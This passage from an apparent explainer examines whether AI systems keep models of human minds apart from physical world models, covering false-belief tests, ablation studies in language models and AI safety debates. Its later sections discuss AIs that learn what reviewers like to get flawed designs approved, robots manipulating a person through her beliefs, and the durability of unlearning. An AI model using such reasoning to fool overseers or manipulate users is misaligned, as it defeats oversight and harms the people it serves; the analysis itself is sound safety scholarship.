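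*World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) gives the opposite argument, that joint training may lead a world model to predict overly optimistic results, which the policy then exploits. This danger arises when the robot plans its own actions and is much smaller when it predicts Ann's. The bigger risk in predicting Ann is that the two models' errors cancel out. Suppose the physical model treats wooden doors as transparent, and the mind model compensates by learning that Ann ignores half of what she sees. Together they may predict her well in her own kitchen, but in a kitchen with no doors on the cupboards, the robot will expect her to overlook things in plain view.

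Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025), in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a predictor of teammates' actions together with a model of the environment. Their system, MATWM, doesn't use the predictor's errors to update the network that encodes observations, because teammates act almost randomly early in training and this noise would spoil the encoding.

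The predictor's only input is the modeller's own history of observations, so nothing in the design represents what a teammate has or hasn't seen. The predicted actions go to the modeller's policy but not to the model of the environment, which therefore has to learn the teammates' behaviour as if it were part of the environment. Deihim and colleagues suggest that MATWM's performance may drop temporarily because the environment model does not keep up when the teammates change.

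MATWM still did well. Over 12 maps in the video game StarCraft, it won an average of 61.1% of its battles. MAMBA, which models all the agents in one joint state, won 45.4%, and MARIE, which combines local models with shared information about the team, won 57.1%. These systems differ in many ways besides the teammate predictor, so Deihim and colleagues also removed parts of MATWM one at a time:

| Task | With the teammate predictor | Without it |
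|---|---|---|
| Battle, three soldiers a side | 83% | 65% |
| Battle, eight soldiers a side | 65% | 0% |
| Cooperative Pong (average reward) | 54.5 | 56.3 |

Predicting teammates seems to help where coordination matters, but not in Pong, where a player mostly needs to follow the ball. The drop to zero probably overstates the benefit, though, because QMIX, an older method with neither a world model nor a teammate predictor, won 60% of its battles on the same eight-soldier map. Removing the predictor may therefore have disrupted the rest of MATWM's design.

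MATWM also has each agent practise in its own imagined world, and Deihim and colleagues note that these worlds can contradict each other. *OverSeer* (2026) explains why separate models for each agent can't prevent this. Each model uses only its own agent's history, so nothing makes the models agree where the agents' views overlap. If the robot imagined one kitchen for Ann and another for Bob, the snack could be in a different cupboard in each. The robot needs to represent Ann's and Bob's beliefs about the snack separately, but it needs a single physical model to track where the snack really is.

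*Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) applies this approach to the car-football game Rocket League, using one model of the scene that receives all four players' actions as separate inputs. It lists the new ways such a model can fail: attributing a change to the wrong player, ignoring one player's actions, or mixing up the effects of several players' actions. Because the players supply the actions, the model can predict how a collision affects the ball without predicting why a player drove into the ball.

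### One network with specialised parts

A designer can also keep a single network and reserve part of its internal state for other agents. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, proposes this for an AI that works with unfamiliar teammates, including people. The network's state at each moment is a list of numbers in two parts:

$$z_t = \left[z_t^{\text{env}},\; z_t^{\text{team}}\right]$$

The network has to reconstruct the modeller's observations using only the environment part, and predict the teammate's next action using only the teammate part. The modeller's and teammate's actions then determine the next state, so the teammate's choices affect the model of the world, unlike in MATWM. When the AI practises in imagination, it can sample different values for the teammate part to prepare for different partners.

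Leroy-Stone presents the design as a proposal and reports no experiments. The two training goals ensure that each part contains the information its own task requires, but they don't prevent it from containing other information. Ann's body is in the robot's camera image, so the environment part has to encode where her hands are, which reveals a good deal about what she will do next. The teammate part draws on everything the robot has observed, so it could easily include the snack's real position.

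## Testing whether the two models are really separate

Someone judging whether the household robot keeps its models of minds and physics separate will learn more from changing one thing at a time and recording which of its predictions change than from reading its design document. A system designed with two separate models can mix information between them during training, and a single network can develop specialised parts that nobody designed.

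The robot predicts what people will do and what will then happen to objects. The tester should score these predictions separately, and should give the robot people's real actions when scoring its predictions about objects. Otherwise, if the robot wrongly predicts which door Ann will open, its predictions about the doors will also be scored as wrong.

### Five tests

The simplest test changes only what the target could see. The tester shows the robot two recordings that differ only in whether Ann is at the window while Bob moves the snack. A separated model changes its prediction of which door she opens but not of where the snack is. A joint model will do the same if its training included plenty of people at windows, but otherwise it will probably predict the same door both times. The tester should therefore include ways of seeing that were rare in training, such as a mirror or a video call.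 It also helps to include changes that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of Ann's coat.

A pair of recordings should count as correct only if both predictions are right. A system that always picks the old cupboard gets half of the single predictions right but none of the pairs, and a system that guesses gets 25% of the pairs. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) scored language models this way on short social and physical problems. Six large models got more than 75% of the pairs right in both areas. GPT-2, a small, much older model, got 9% of the social pairs and 5% of the physical ones. It did worse than guessing because it tended to give the same answer to both versions of a problem.

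The next test changes only the physics. Suppose Bob locks the right-hand cupboard while Ann is out, after she has watched him put the snack there. A separated model changes its prediction of what happens when she pulls the door. It keeps the beliefs and goals it attributed to her, and still predicts that she will try that door. When the door doesn't open, her belief about the door should change, but her goal should stay the same. A joint model may have learned that people who want a snack nearly always end up with one. When Ann walks away with nothing, it may conclude that she wasn't hungry, and fail to predict that she will look for food elsewhere. (If Ann knows about the lock, a separated model should predict that she fetches the key, so in that case only her goal has to stay put.)

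A joint model has no separate entry for Ann's goal, so the tester can't look it up. The tester can instead train a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates the goal from the numbers inside the network. But a successful probe shows only that the network contains information about the goal, and a large network contains information about almost everything in its input. To find out whether the network uses this information to predict Ann's action, the tester has to change the numbers the probe uses and check whether the prediction changes.

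Moving a person the robot already knows to a new place tests whether the robot can reuse what it has learned about her. If Ann is in a friend's kitchen, a separated model combines her tastes and forgetfulness with the new layout. A joint model may predict that she will go to the cupboard on the left, because that is where she goes at home, or make the same predictions it would make for a stranger. To measure how much the robot's history of Ann helps, the tester can delete it and run the test again in both kitchens. Suppose the robot predicts 90% of her choices correctly at home and 84% in the friend's kitchen, but only 60% in either place without the history. The history then improves accuracy by 30 percentage points at home and 24 in the new kitchen, so the robot keeps 80% of the benefit when Ann moves.

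A new target in a known place tests the physical model in the same way. When a visitor uses Ann's kitchen, a separated model should immediately predict objects as well as it did before. Only its predictions of the visitor's choices should get worse, and they should improve as it watches her. A joint model may get worse at both. If the tap drips unless someone turns it off hard, and Ann and Bob always do, the joint model may never have learned that it can drip. It will then be wrong about the tap even when the tester tells it what the visitor does.

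The people in these two tests must differ from each other, and so must the kitchens. If Ann and the visitor have the same habits, a model with no information about individuals will pass.

The last test disables one part of the system and measures how much each kind of prediction worsens. If the mind model is separate, turning it off should ruin predictions about people but not affect predictions about objects. Turning off the physical model should damage both kinds, because the mind model needs facts from it, but predictions about people should recover if the tester supplies those facts by hand. In a joint model with no specialised parts, removing any part should damage both kinds about equally.

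The tester also has to remove random parts of the same size for comparison, since removing any large enough part does some harm. Once the facts are supplied, removing the model of minds has to harm only predictions about people, and removing the physical model has to harm only predictions about the physical world. If only the predictions about people ever suffer, they may simply be more fragile. Researchers on human brains ruled out that possibility with evidence from people with Williams syndrome.

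Of these tests, only disabling parts of the system shows whether its knowledge of minds is stored separately, which matters to someone who wants to inspect, limit or remove that knowledge. A large network with varied training could pass all the others without this separation, because they measure whether the system can recombine what it has learned. That is often all a buyer needs to know.

### Sally and Anne

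The best-known test for a mind model is much simpler than any of these. In the version that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used with children in 1985, Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Sally's belief has to be false because otherwise the child could answer correctly by naming the marble's actual location. The story of Ann's snack is also a *false-belief test*.

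Passing a false-belief test is decent evidence that a four-year-old can track what other people believe, because the child has probably never heard the story. A language model has read the story many times, along with articles that explain the answer. Even if the names and objects are new, a model can sometimes answer correctly without tracking beliefs. In the usual version, the right answer is the first container mentioned, so a model can pass by always naming that one. Phrases such as "while she was out" are also clues, because writers rarely mention that someone left the room unless it matters later.

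Small changes to the story expose these shortcuts. Sally can stay and watch, the box can be made of glass, or Anne can phone her about the move. In each version Sally will look in the box, so the first-container rule gives the wrong answer. A system that gets the original story right but these versions wrong has learned how such stories usually go without learning how people come to know things by seeing or hearing.

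A system can pass every version of a false-belief test without having anything specific to minds. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) pairs false-belief stories with stories about outdated records. In one of them, a transit agency moves a bus to an hour later while the old printed timetables are still in circulation, and the reader has to say what the timetable shows. A system can answer both this story and the Sally-Anne false-belief story by keeping an old record apart from the present facts. To find evidence of a model of minds, a tester has to include something that only minds do, such as forming a new belief from a hint or acting on a wish.

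### Scores since 2023

Early results on language models looked contradictory. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that the newest models solved most of a set of false-belief stories. Tomer Ullman responded the same year by making small changes to such stories, such as making the container transparent. The model he tested still answered as though the character couldn't see inside. Both findings make sense if these models had mostly learned how such stories usually go.

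Later tests made the alterations systematic. ExploreToM, a program from 2024, searches for stories that a given model gets wrong, and GPT-4o's accuracy on such stories fell as low as 9%. Because the program was looking for failures, this figure shows that they were easy to find, not how often GPT-4o fails in general. MuMA-ToM, from about the same time, added video, with questions about several people interacting in a home.

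These scores come from models that are now about two years old, and current ones do much better on comparable material. In Wang and Tong's October 2026 evaluation, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 84% on story questions from a test called DynToM. PICTURE, the best earlier method designed specifically for reasoning about minds, scored 80.85%. So a general model with no special framework now does better than at least some of the frameworks researchers built to make up for such models' weaknesses. Wang and Tong's own system did better still on DynToM, and it scored 94.00% on RecToM, a set of 400 questions about conversations between a recommender and someone looking for a recommendation.

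DynToM scores provide little evidence about whether a system models other agents' minds separately from the physical world. The benchmark mixes questions about beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions, and has no matching questions about objects, so a joint model and a separated one could get the same score.

### Answering and acting

Most of these benchmarks also test only whether a system can answer questions. Liu and colleagues criticize existing ones, including MuMA-ToM, for not evaluating a system while it interacts with anyone. A robot has to notice without prompting that somebody's belief matters, and then act accordingly.

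A model can correctly identify what a person knows but fail to predict what that person will do. SimpleToM, another test from 2024, has stories such as one about a shopper who picks up a tube of crisps without knowing that they have gone mouldy. Most models correctly answered that she didn't know about the mould, but they did much worse when asked whether she would pay for the crisps or report them, although the second answer follows from the first. Newer models may well have closed this gap, but a tester shouldn't assume that they have.

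The household robot can be tested on two versions of the same situation, in which Ann walks in and says that she is getting her snack, which Bob has moved. A helpful robot tells her where it is now if she was out when Bob moved it, and keeps quiet if she watched him. A robot that always announces the location gets one of the two right, so the test should again count pairs in which both responses are right. Zhang and colleagues' simulated home, in which a helper had to guess another agent's goal and then assist, is closer to this test than a questionnaire is.

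If the robot stores Ann's beliefs explicitly, the tester can also edit one. Changing "left" to "right" should change what the robot says about Ann, which door it expects her to open and whether it warns her. If only what it says changes, the robot is basing its actions on something other than the stored belief.

### Finding and removing units in language models

Researchers have studied the internals of language models more thoroughly than those of any other joint models. The usual method, borrowed from brain imaging, compares responses to stories about beliefs with responses to stories about photographs. A researcher runs a model on both kinds of story, picks the units (single numbers in the network's internal state) that respond most differently to the two, sets them to zero and tests the model again. Han and colleagues report that an earlier study found language units this way and confirmed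 that language tasks depended on them, but got mixed results for reasoning.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search in 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. The researchers removed the top 1% of "theory of mind" units and tested the language models on three sets of false-belief questions. As controls, they removed the 1% of units that responded least, and random sets of the same size, drawn 15 times for each model. Removing the supposed theory-of-mind units hurt performance no more than removing the control units did. On all three sets, removing units picked by comparing hard sums with easy ones hurt performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

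This result shows neither separation nor overlap, because the method didn't find units that affected the answer. It used only ten stories of each kind, and a unit can respond strongly to belief stories without affecting the answer.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used far more material, 1,400 items covering false beliefs, bargaining games, moral judgement and what speakers mean. They removed up to 1% of the units in each of 20 models and compared this with removing the same number of the least selective units. Performance fell on theory-of-mind questions and on *pragmatics*, the understanding of irony, hints and other things that people mean without saying. It did not clearly fall on basic language tests, but the estimate was too uncertain to show that performance fell more on pragmatics than on basic language.

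The effects are small. If we read the reported figures as changes in log-odds, removing the units that the search picked out lowers a theory-of-mind score of 70% by 5 or 6 percentage points. Removing the control units lowers it nearly as much, so only about 1 point of the drop is specific to the selected units. Two of the four kinds of material, false beliefs and bargaining games, produced most of this difference.

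Tsvilodub and colleagues take the result as suggestive evidence that reasoning about minds and understanding what people mean share some mechanisms. A side result is more relevant to whether the models of minds and the physical world are separate. In a smaller set of models, removing the theory-of-mind units did about as much harm to *entity tracking*, which is keeping track of what is where as a text describes changes. Entity tracking is a job for a physical model, so this result suggests overlap, though the study wasn't designed to compare minds with physics.

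### Shared and separate neurons

Han and colleagues did make that comparison, with a better way of choosing what to remove. Their six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters and came from four families. The 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different right answers. In one version Ali goes to the gym every day, and the model has to say what Ali wants. In the other Ali goes to the library. Every neuron then gets a score:

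$$\text{score}_i = (z_i - z'_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the neuron's activity in the two versions, and the last factor is how much a small change in that activity would shift the answer. A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to the difference between gym and library and affects the answer. This requirement addresses the weakness in Jamaa and colleagues' method.

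Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks of the same kind and 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. With 2,000 neurons on each list, that is roughly 460 and 120 shared neurons. Two random lists would share about 2, so even tasks of different kinds share far more neurons than expected by chance.

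They then removed each task's neurons and tested the models on the other tasks. "Removing" here means giving a neuron the activity it would have had in the other version of the problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The drops in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Neurons removed | Drop on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
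| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training produces some division between physical and social reasoning, and the controls are good. GPT-2, which could do the language tasks but not the others, showed no comparable division among the three kinds of reasoning. Similar wording within each kind of task explained only part of the overlap.

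The social row is the weakest, however. Its difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.074$), and removing other tasks' neurons lowered performance on the social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half as much as removing social neurons did. The right-hand column also combines three kinds of task, so we can't tell from it how removing social neurons affects physical reasoning specifically.

The choice of tasks also limits what the result shows. The belief task asks whether Ali, who is in a bakery and sees a candle inside, believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. Nobody in the task has a false belief, so a model never has to distinguish Ali's view from the facts. Most of the physical tasks ask for a label, such as whether a rubber duck floats or sinks, rather than a prediction of a sequence of events. The result is therefore about two kinds of question, and only loosely about a mind model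 and a physical model of the same scene.

The division also looks sharper when fewer neurons are counted as important. Among the top 0.05% of neurons, tasks of the same kind overlap 5.4 times as much as tasks of different kinds, but among the top 5% the ratio is only 1.4. Each kind of reasoning seems to have a small specialised core inside a much larger shared network.

Some large models have parts that look like ready-made modules. In a *mixture of experts*, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) recorded which of the 128 experts in Cohere's Command A+ handled which kinds of text, grouped them on that basis, and only then disabled experts to see what they were needed for. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared under this test. Testers who see a chart of which parts are active for which task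 should also ask what happens when those parts are disabled.

### Tracing how a model follows a belief

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps by which a language model gets from a story to an answer. It uses simple stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without the other noticing. The researchers altered the model's internal activity at chosen points and observed how its answer changed.

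Prakash and colleagues found that the network tags items in the story by their order. To answer a question about a character's belief, it looks back to fetch the tag of the right state, then looks back again to fetch the word for that state. If the story says that one character can see the other, a further tag lets the network fetch what the observed character did and add it to the observer's beliefs. This last step acts as a perception function, though nobody designed it. But they studied only belief stories, so their result doesn't show whether the network uses the same lookups for objects.

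*Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for research on how models work, reports "belief heads" in the Pythia and OLMo models. These are attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another. Masking them affected a model's ability to tell what someone believes from what is true. In Pythia-1B, the effect of masking grew along with this ability during training, which makes a coincidence unlikely. This is some evidence that the models have parts specialised in belief rather than general knowledge, but it isn't evidence about how they predict the behaviour of objects.

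*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) is the most direct test of the rival explanation. The experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with some checks in Gemma-2-27B-it. One group of attention heads, in the middle layers, tracks whether a representation has diverged from the current state of the world. Another group, in later layers, retrieves the answer. The middle-layer heads aren't specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues also tested false photographs and problems containing no natural language.

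The suspicion about the bus timetable seems to be right for these models. They pass the false-belief test largely by using general mechanisms for outdated information, so their handling of minds overlaps with their handling of the physical world. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also do something specific to beliefs.

Two other results are consistent with this. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that a model separates belief from reality by how it routes information, and uses one shared slot for the value itself. Neuroscience News describes a 2025 study in which social reasoning depended heavily on how a model encodes the positions of words, one of the most general mechanisms in a language model.

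### Building the parts in

A designer who wants separate parts can also train them deliberately. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, took two language models with about a billion parameters each and made four copies of every layer, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A router sends each word to one of the four. Training had three stages:

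1. The copies trained on 3,055 worked examples in which another language model had labelled every sentence with the expert it belonged to.
2. The experts stayed fixed while the router trained on the same examples. Its objective was to help predict the next word, not to match the labels.
3. The whole system trained on 939,000 ordinary examples with no labels.

The experts stayed specialised through the last stage of training, even though nothing in that stage rewarded keeping them apart. Disabling the logic expert made performance on mathematics much worse, while disabling the social expert slightly improved it. As a control, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained the same design with random labels in the first stage. Averaged over their benchmarks, the version with meaningful labels scored 36.3% and the control 33.6% with one base model, and 38.7% and 37.6% with the other. Specialisation therefore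 didn't reduce accuracy on average, and may have slightly increased it.

The evidence for a separate social expert is again the least convincing. On ToMi, a set of false-belief questions with two possible answers each, the specialised models scored 53.6% and 59.2%, not far above guessing, so they had little theory of mind to separate. Disabling the world expert also hurt performance on some of the social tasks. And when AlKhamissi and colleagues searched for theory-of-mind units with the method from brain imaging, they didn't find the social expert, although the same kind of search found the language and logic experts. They attribute this to the small number of stories, ten pairs compared with 240 for language.

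The world expert is also less relevant than its name suggests, because it holds general knowledge, such as history, and none of the four experts is for physics. AlKhamissi and colleagues mention an expert for intuitive physics as a possible extension. With that fifth expert, researchers could run the removal test that matters for the household robot by disabling the social expert and checking whether the model can still locate the snack when it can no longer predict where Ann will look.

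## Deciding how much an AI should model human minds

A developer who can switch off a network's social expert also has to decide when to switch it off. The household robot is little use to Ann unless it can work out what she wants and what she has seen. A system that designs turbine blades may never need to know that people can have false beliefs, and some safety researchers would prefer it not to know. Others think a powerful AI can be safe only if it has a good model of human minds.

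### An AI that understands matter but not minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, proposed a very strict limit. Here, a *genie* is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines a *behaviorist genie* as one that avoids modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. Such an AI could still understand materials and machines extremely well.

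Suppose such a genie runs a power grid. Demand rises every evening when people come home and cook. The genie could predict this from the hour and the temperature, treating the whole city as a device. It couldn't represent that Ann is cooking early because she has heard a rumour of a power cut.

The limit on modelling minds is meant to stop the AI from manipulating its programmers and to make it harder for the AI to improve itself. It should also keep the AI from modelling alien civilisations or distant superintelligences, which might influence an AI that modelled them closely. The remaining aims address the possibility that a detailed enough model of a person would itself be a person.

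Arbital describes two ways to build a behaviorist genie. In one, the AI monitors its own modelling and switches to an approved model whenever a problem might become a problem about minds. It would need a reliable way to recognise such problems, including those about things that people merely affect. There are many of these, since even where a snack will be tomorrow depends on Ann. In the other design, the AI can't improve itself and uses only algorithms that its designers understand. People could approve each new subject before the AI models it, but if it proposed one every second, they would have to make 86,400 decisions a day.

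The entry concedes that the restriction is severe and would block many obvious ways for an AI to learn what people value. A reply posted below it argues that developers would never accept such a loss of usefulness. It also argues that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, it probably has something deeply wrong with it that will cause trouble some other way. This second point is a good reason not to rely on the restriction alone, but a weaker objection to using it as an extra precaution, the way factories put guards on machines they already believe to be safe.

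### Audits and oversight

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue more modestly that safety researchers should put more work into designs that do without human models, but they don't want to forbid such models. By human models they mean models of how people think and judge, including what people approve of when they have little time or information, which can differ from what those people would want on reflection.

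Their main example is an advanced AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first run it on data from an invented city, then on data from stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and measurements. The developers must then decide whether to trust the AI with the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant say the reliability of reviewers' approval depends on how much the AI knows about the reviewers. Suppose an AI designs trains, half the designs it might produce are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows about trains but not about people, perhaps only 10% of its bad designs will happen to look good to reviewers, so an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If it has learned what reviewers like, perhaps 80% of its bad designs will look good to them. An approved design then has only a 53% chance of being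 good, even though the reviewers are just as careful.

Leaving out human models doesn't remove this problem entirely. Developers who reject a flawed design will adjust the AI and try again, which also selects for designs that fool them. If every version of the AI produces a bad design and reviewers catch 90% of these, the chance that at least one of ten designs gets through is 65%. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection is much weaker than when an AI uses a model of its reviewers to search for a design, because developers make far fewer attempts than the AI would.

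Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in a discussion with Garrabrant that human oversight teaches an AI about people. Reviewers who judge only results, such as whether the trains run on time, reveal fairly little about themselves. But Shah and Garrabrant both want reviewers to judge the AI's reasoning too, and an AI that has to satisfy them will learn how they think. Avoiding human models could therefore mean giving up a kind of oversight that might make the AI much safer.

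Shah also thinks that an AI's task affects how much it learns about people far more than its training method does. Feedback on reasoning might multiply what a physics AI knows about people by ten (a figure he made up), but it would add almost nothing to what a marketing AI knows. He would therefore prefer developers to apply AI to physics and engineering rather than sales.

Garrabrant and Shah also disagreed about how well overseers can detect manipulation, although both doubted that this was their main disagreement. Garrabrant thought that with twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether an AI thinking about people was trying to manipulate them. Shah was considerably more optimistic about oversight, and thought the underlying difference was how hopeful each of them was about AI safety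 in general. The removal experiments on language models partly support Garrabrant's pessimism, since researchers still have trouble finding the parts that matter for social reasoning. They also weaken the case for his plan, because physical and social reasoning share much of the same network, which makes it harder to verify that an AI is thinking only about physics.

### What a mistake could do

A developer with a correct theory of safe AI might still make errors implementing it. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that such errors are worse in a system that knows a lot about people. Their example is a misplaced minus sign that makes the AI pursue the opposite of its intended goal. If the goal was to solve puzzles, the AI would avoid solving them. The household robot's goal is to put the snack where Ann will look for it. With the sign reversed, it would use its model of her beliefs to put the snack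 where she won't look. A robot with no model of her beliefs would do less harm, because it couldn't predict where she would look.

They also argue that a robot that can model people needs little more to manipulate them. Before the robot speaks to Ann, it can use her update rule to predict what each possible message would lead her to believe, and her choice rule to predict what she would then do. An honest robot picks the message that will make her beliefs most accurate, while a manipulative one picks the message most likely to make her take the action it is aiming for. The two can have the same model of Ann and differ only in what they maximise, so a small error in the objective could make an honest robot manipulative.

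An AI can mislead people without a model of their minds. If it is rewarded whenever people approve of its work, it can learn by trial and error that long reports win approval, without representing why. A model of minds mainly lets an AI manipulate people on the first attempt and in new situations, where trial and error would be slow or easy to notice.

A third danger is that if an AI cares about human welfare, other people or AIs can threaten that welfare to make it cooperate. A burglar might threaten to hurt Ann unless the robot unlocks the door, which would have no effect on a robot that didn't care about her. This is a reason for caution about giving an AI human values, but not about giving it an accurate mind model that it uses only to make predictions.

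### Simulated people and unplanned agents

Nick Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for the mistreatment of morally important beings that exist inside a computation. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a model of a person might come to share whatever properties make people matter morally. If an AI predicted Ann's reaction to terrible news by simulating her brain in full detail, the simulation might suffer, and the AI might then delete it.

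The models of Ann described so far are planners with a few numbers for her tastes and forgetfulness, and they are unlikely to suffer. But no one knows how much detail a model would need before it could suffer, because predicting a mind accurately doesn't establish whether the model feels anything. The number of runs could also be very large. A robot that kept 50 candidate models of Ann and ran each once a second would make 4.3 million runs a day.

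The behaviorist genie's designers would want a *nonperson predicate*, a test that certifies that a program is not a person. The test can fail to certify some harmless programs, but it must never certify a person, and it has to pass enough programs for the AI to work. Nobody has such a test. The best available precaution is probably to use the simplest model that predicts well enough, which also saves computation. The incentive to keep the model simple weakens when a user wants to know exactly how one person would respond to something.

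Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that an AI built to predict agents may end up containing some. The robot runs a small planner to predict which door Ann will open. This planner is harmless because the robot treats its output as a prediction about Ann. In a large trained network, no designer specifies what each part's output is for, and a part that had learned to pursue goals in order to predict people might begin to influence what the network does. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly.

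### Finding useful work for it

An AI with no knowledge of people is hard to put to good use. The transit system is for passengers, so the AI has to know where they want to go and how long they will wait. The city could try to write this down as a formula, such as the average journey time, but people usually leave something they care about out of such formulas. An AI that minimised the average might give the outer suburbs no trains. An AI that understands the people making a vague request can much more easily turn it into the right formula.

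Kumar and Garrabrant raise these difficulties themselves, and add that almost any task people set contains information about humans. Even a collection of abstract puzzles contains clues about who designed them and why. Some human skills may also be so useful that developers will want to copy them, even if this gives the AI information about human preferences.

Some tasks avoid most of these problems. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins using very little information about people. A proposal called STEM AI would extend this approach by training a powerful system only on science, engineering and mathematics, and inspecting its internals for signs that it was modeling anything else. The system might design new materials or medicines, but it couldn't help much with research on making other AIs do what people want, because that research requires modeling people. It might therefore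 speed up technological progress without making technology safer.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early on whether to use human models, and then model people either very well or not at all. This seems too strict for a household robot. It could know Ann's tastes and what she has seen, but have only a crude model of how arguments or flattery would change her mind. Arbital mentions a similar compromise, in which the AI understands some of its programmers' intentions but not enough psychology to manipulate them. But both kinds of knowledge concern how Ann updates her beliefs, so a robot that can predict what she will conclude from an empty shelf can also predict how emptying the shelf would change her beliefs.

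### Learning what people want

The opposite approach is to make an AI safe by giving it a good model of human beliefs and preferences. Researchers who work on *active inference* published a detailed sketch of this idea in 2024. In their theory, an agent uses perception to update its model of the world and acts to make the world match that model. Their AI would learn the structure of another agent's world model, including which things that agent distinguishes and how it thinks they are connected. It could start by assuming that the other agent is like itself, but it would need to go beyond that assumption with someone who thinks differently, as a teacher does with a pupil.

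In active inference, an agent's model of the world includes its preferences, as expectations about how things ought to go. The sketch therefore measures a person's well-being by how probable their experiences $d$ are under their own model:

$$\text{well-being} = \log P(d), \qquad \text{harm} = -\log P(d)$$

The harm is 0.7 nats if Ann's model gives her experiences a probability of one half, and 4.6 nats if it gives them 1%. The AI would act to keep this harm low. It would also try to reduce its uncertainty about Ann, for example by asking what she meant before carrying out a request.

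The researchers present this as a concept because nobody has built an agent that can learn models of other agents' minds this way. They accept that understanding others doesn't make an AI kind, and that even a benevolent AI might deceive people for their own good. They also note that alignment doesn't always require a model of minds, since gut bacteria mostly serve our interests without modeling our thoughts.

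A more basic difficulty is that Ann can expect something without wanting it. If Bob has eaten her snack every day this week, she expects an empty shelf, and a measure based on her ordinary expectations would count the empty shelf as good for her. The AI has to separate the expectations that express her goals from those that express only her beliefs about what will happen.

Any system that learns values from behaviour needs this separation. A learner that can't represent Ann's false belief about the snack will conclude that she wanted something else from the left cupboard, and may bring her a cup. A learner that can represent it will conclude that she wanted the snack. To help her, it then has to combine her goal with its own beliefs. If $b$ gives the probability of each state $s$ and $u$ gives the value to Ann of opening door $a$ in that state, then Ann chooses the door with the highest value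 of the first sum below, and the robot should recommend the door with the highest value of the second:

$$\sum_s b_{\text{Ann}}(s)\, u_{\text{Ann}}(a, s) \qquad\qquad \sum_s b_{\text{robot}}(s)\, u_{\text{Ann}}(a, s)$$

Suppose finding the snack is worth 1 to Ann. If she is 90% sure it is on the left, she values opening the left door at 0.9. If the robot is 99% sure it is on the right, it values the left door at 0.01 on her behalf and the right door at 0.99. The robot should therefore tell her to try the right door. If it copied her behaviour instead, it would open the wrong door.

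Even with a separate model of minds, an AI can't distinguish a person's goals from their irrationality by observing behaviour alone, without further assumptions. The separation also creates a safety risk. To learn what Ann wants, the robot has to know where her beliefs are wrong, which is also what someone would need to know to exploit her.

### Limits for systems trained on human text

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. The leading systems have since been trained on enormous amounts of human text, and they answer most questions about other people's beliefs correctly. A developer who wants a system to know less about minds now has to filter the training data, remove the knowledge after training, or confine it to one part of the network during training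 and then delete that part.

Nearly all the research on these methods concerns dangerous technical knowledge, mostly in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked the filtered knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore it. *DETER* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), found that filtering individual words and word fragments becomes more effective as models grow.

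Removing knowledge after training, or *unlearning*, is much less durable than filtering it out of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a few hundred steps of further training, using negligible computation, restored a removed ability. Undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computation.

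Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested the option of confining knowledge to one part of a network. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its biology:

1. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other hidden units for biology.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, training changed only the reserved parts.
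3. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
4. The remaining articles changed the whole network, as in ordinary training.
5. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

They then trained the model on biology again, and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost the subject:

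| How they removed biology | Steps until it returned |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
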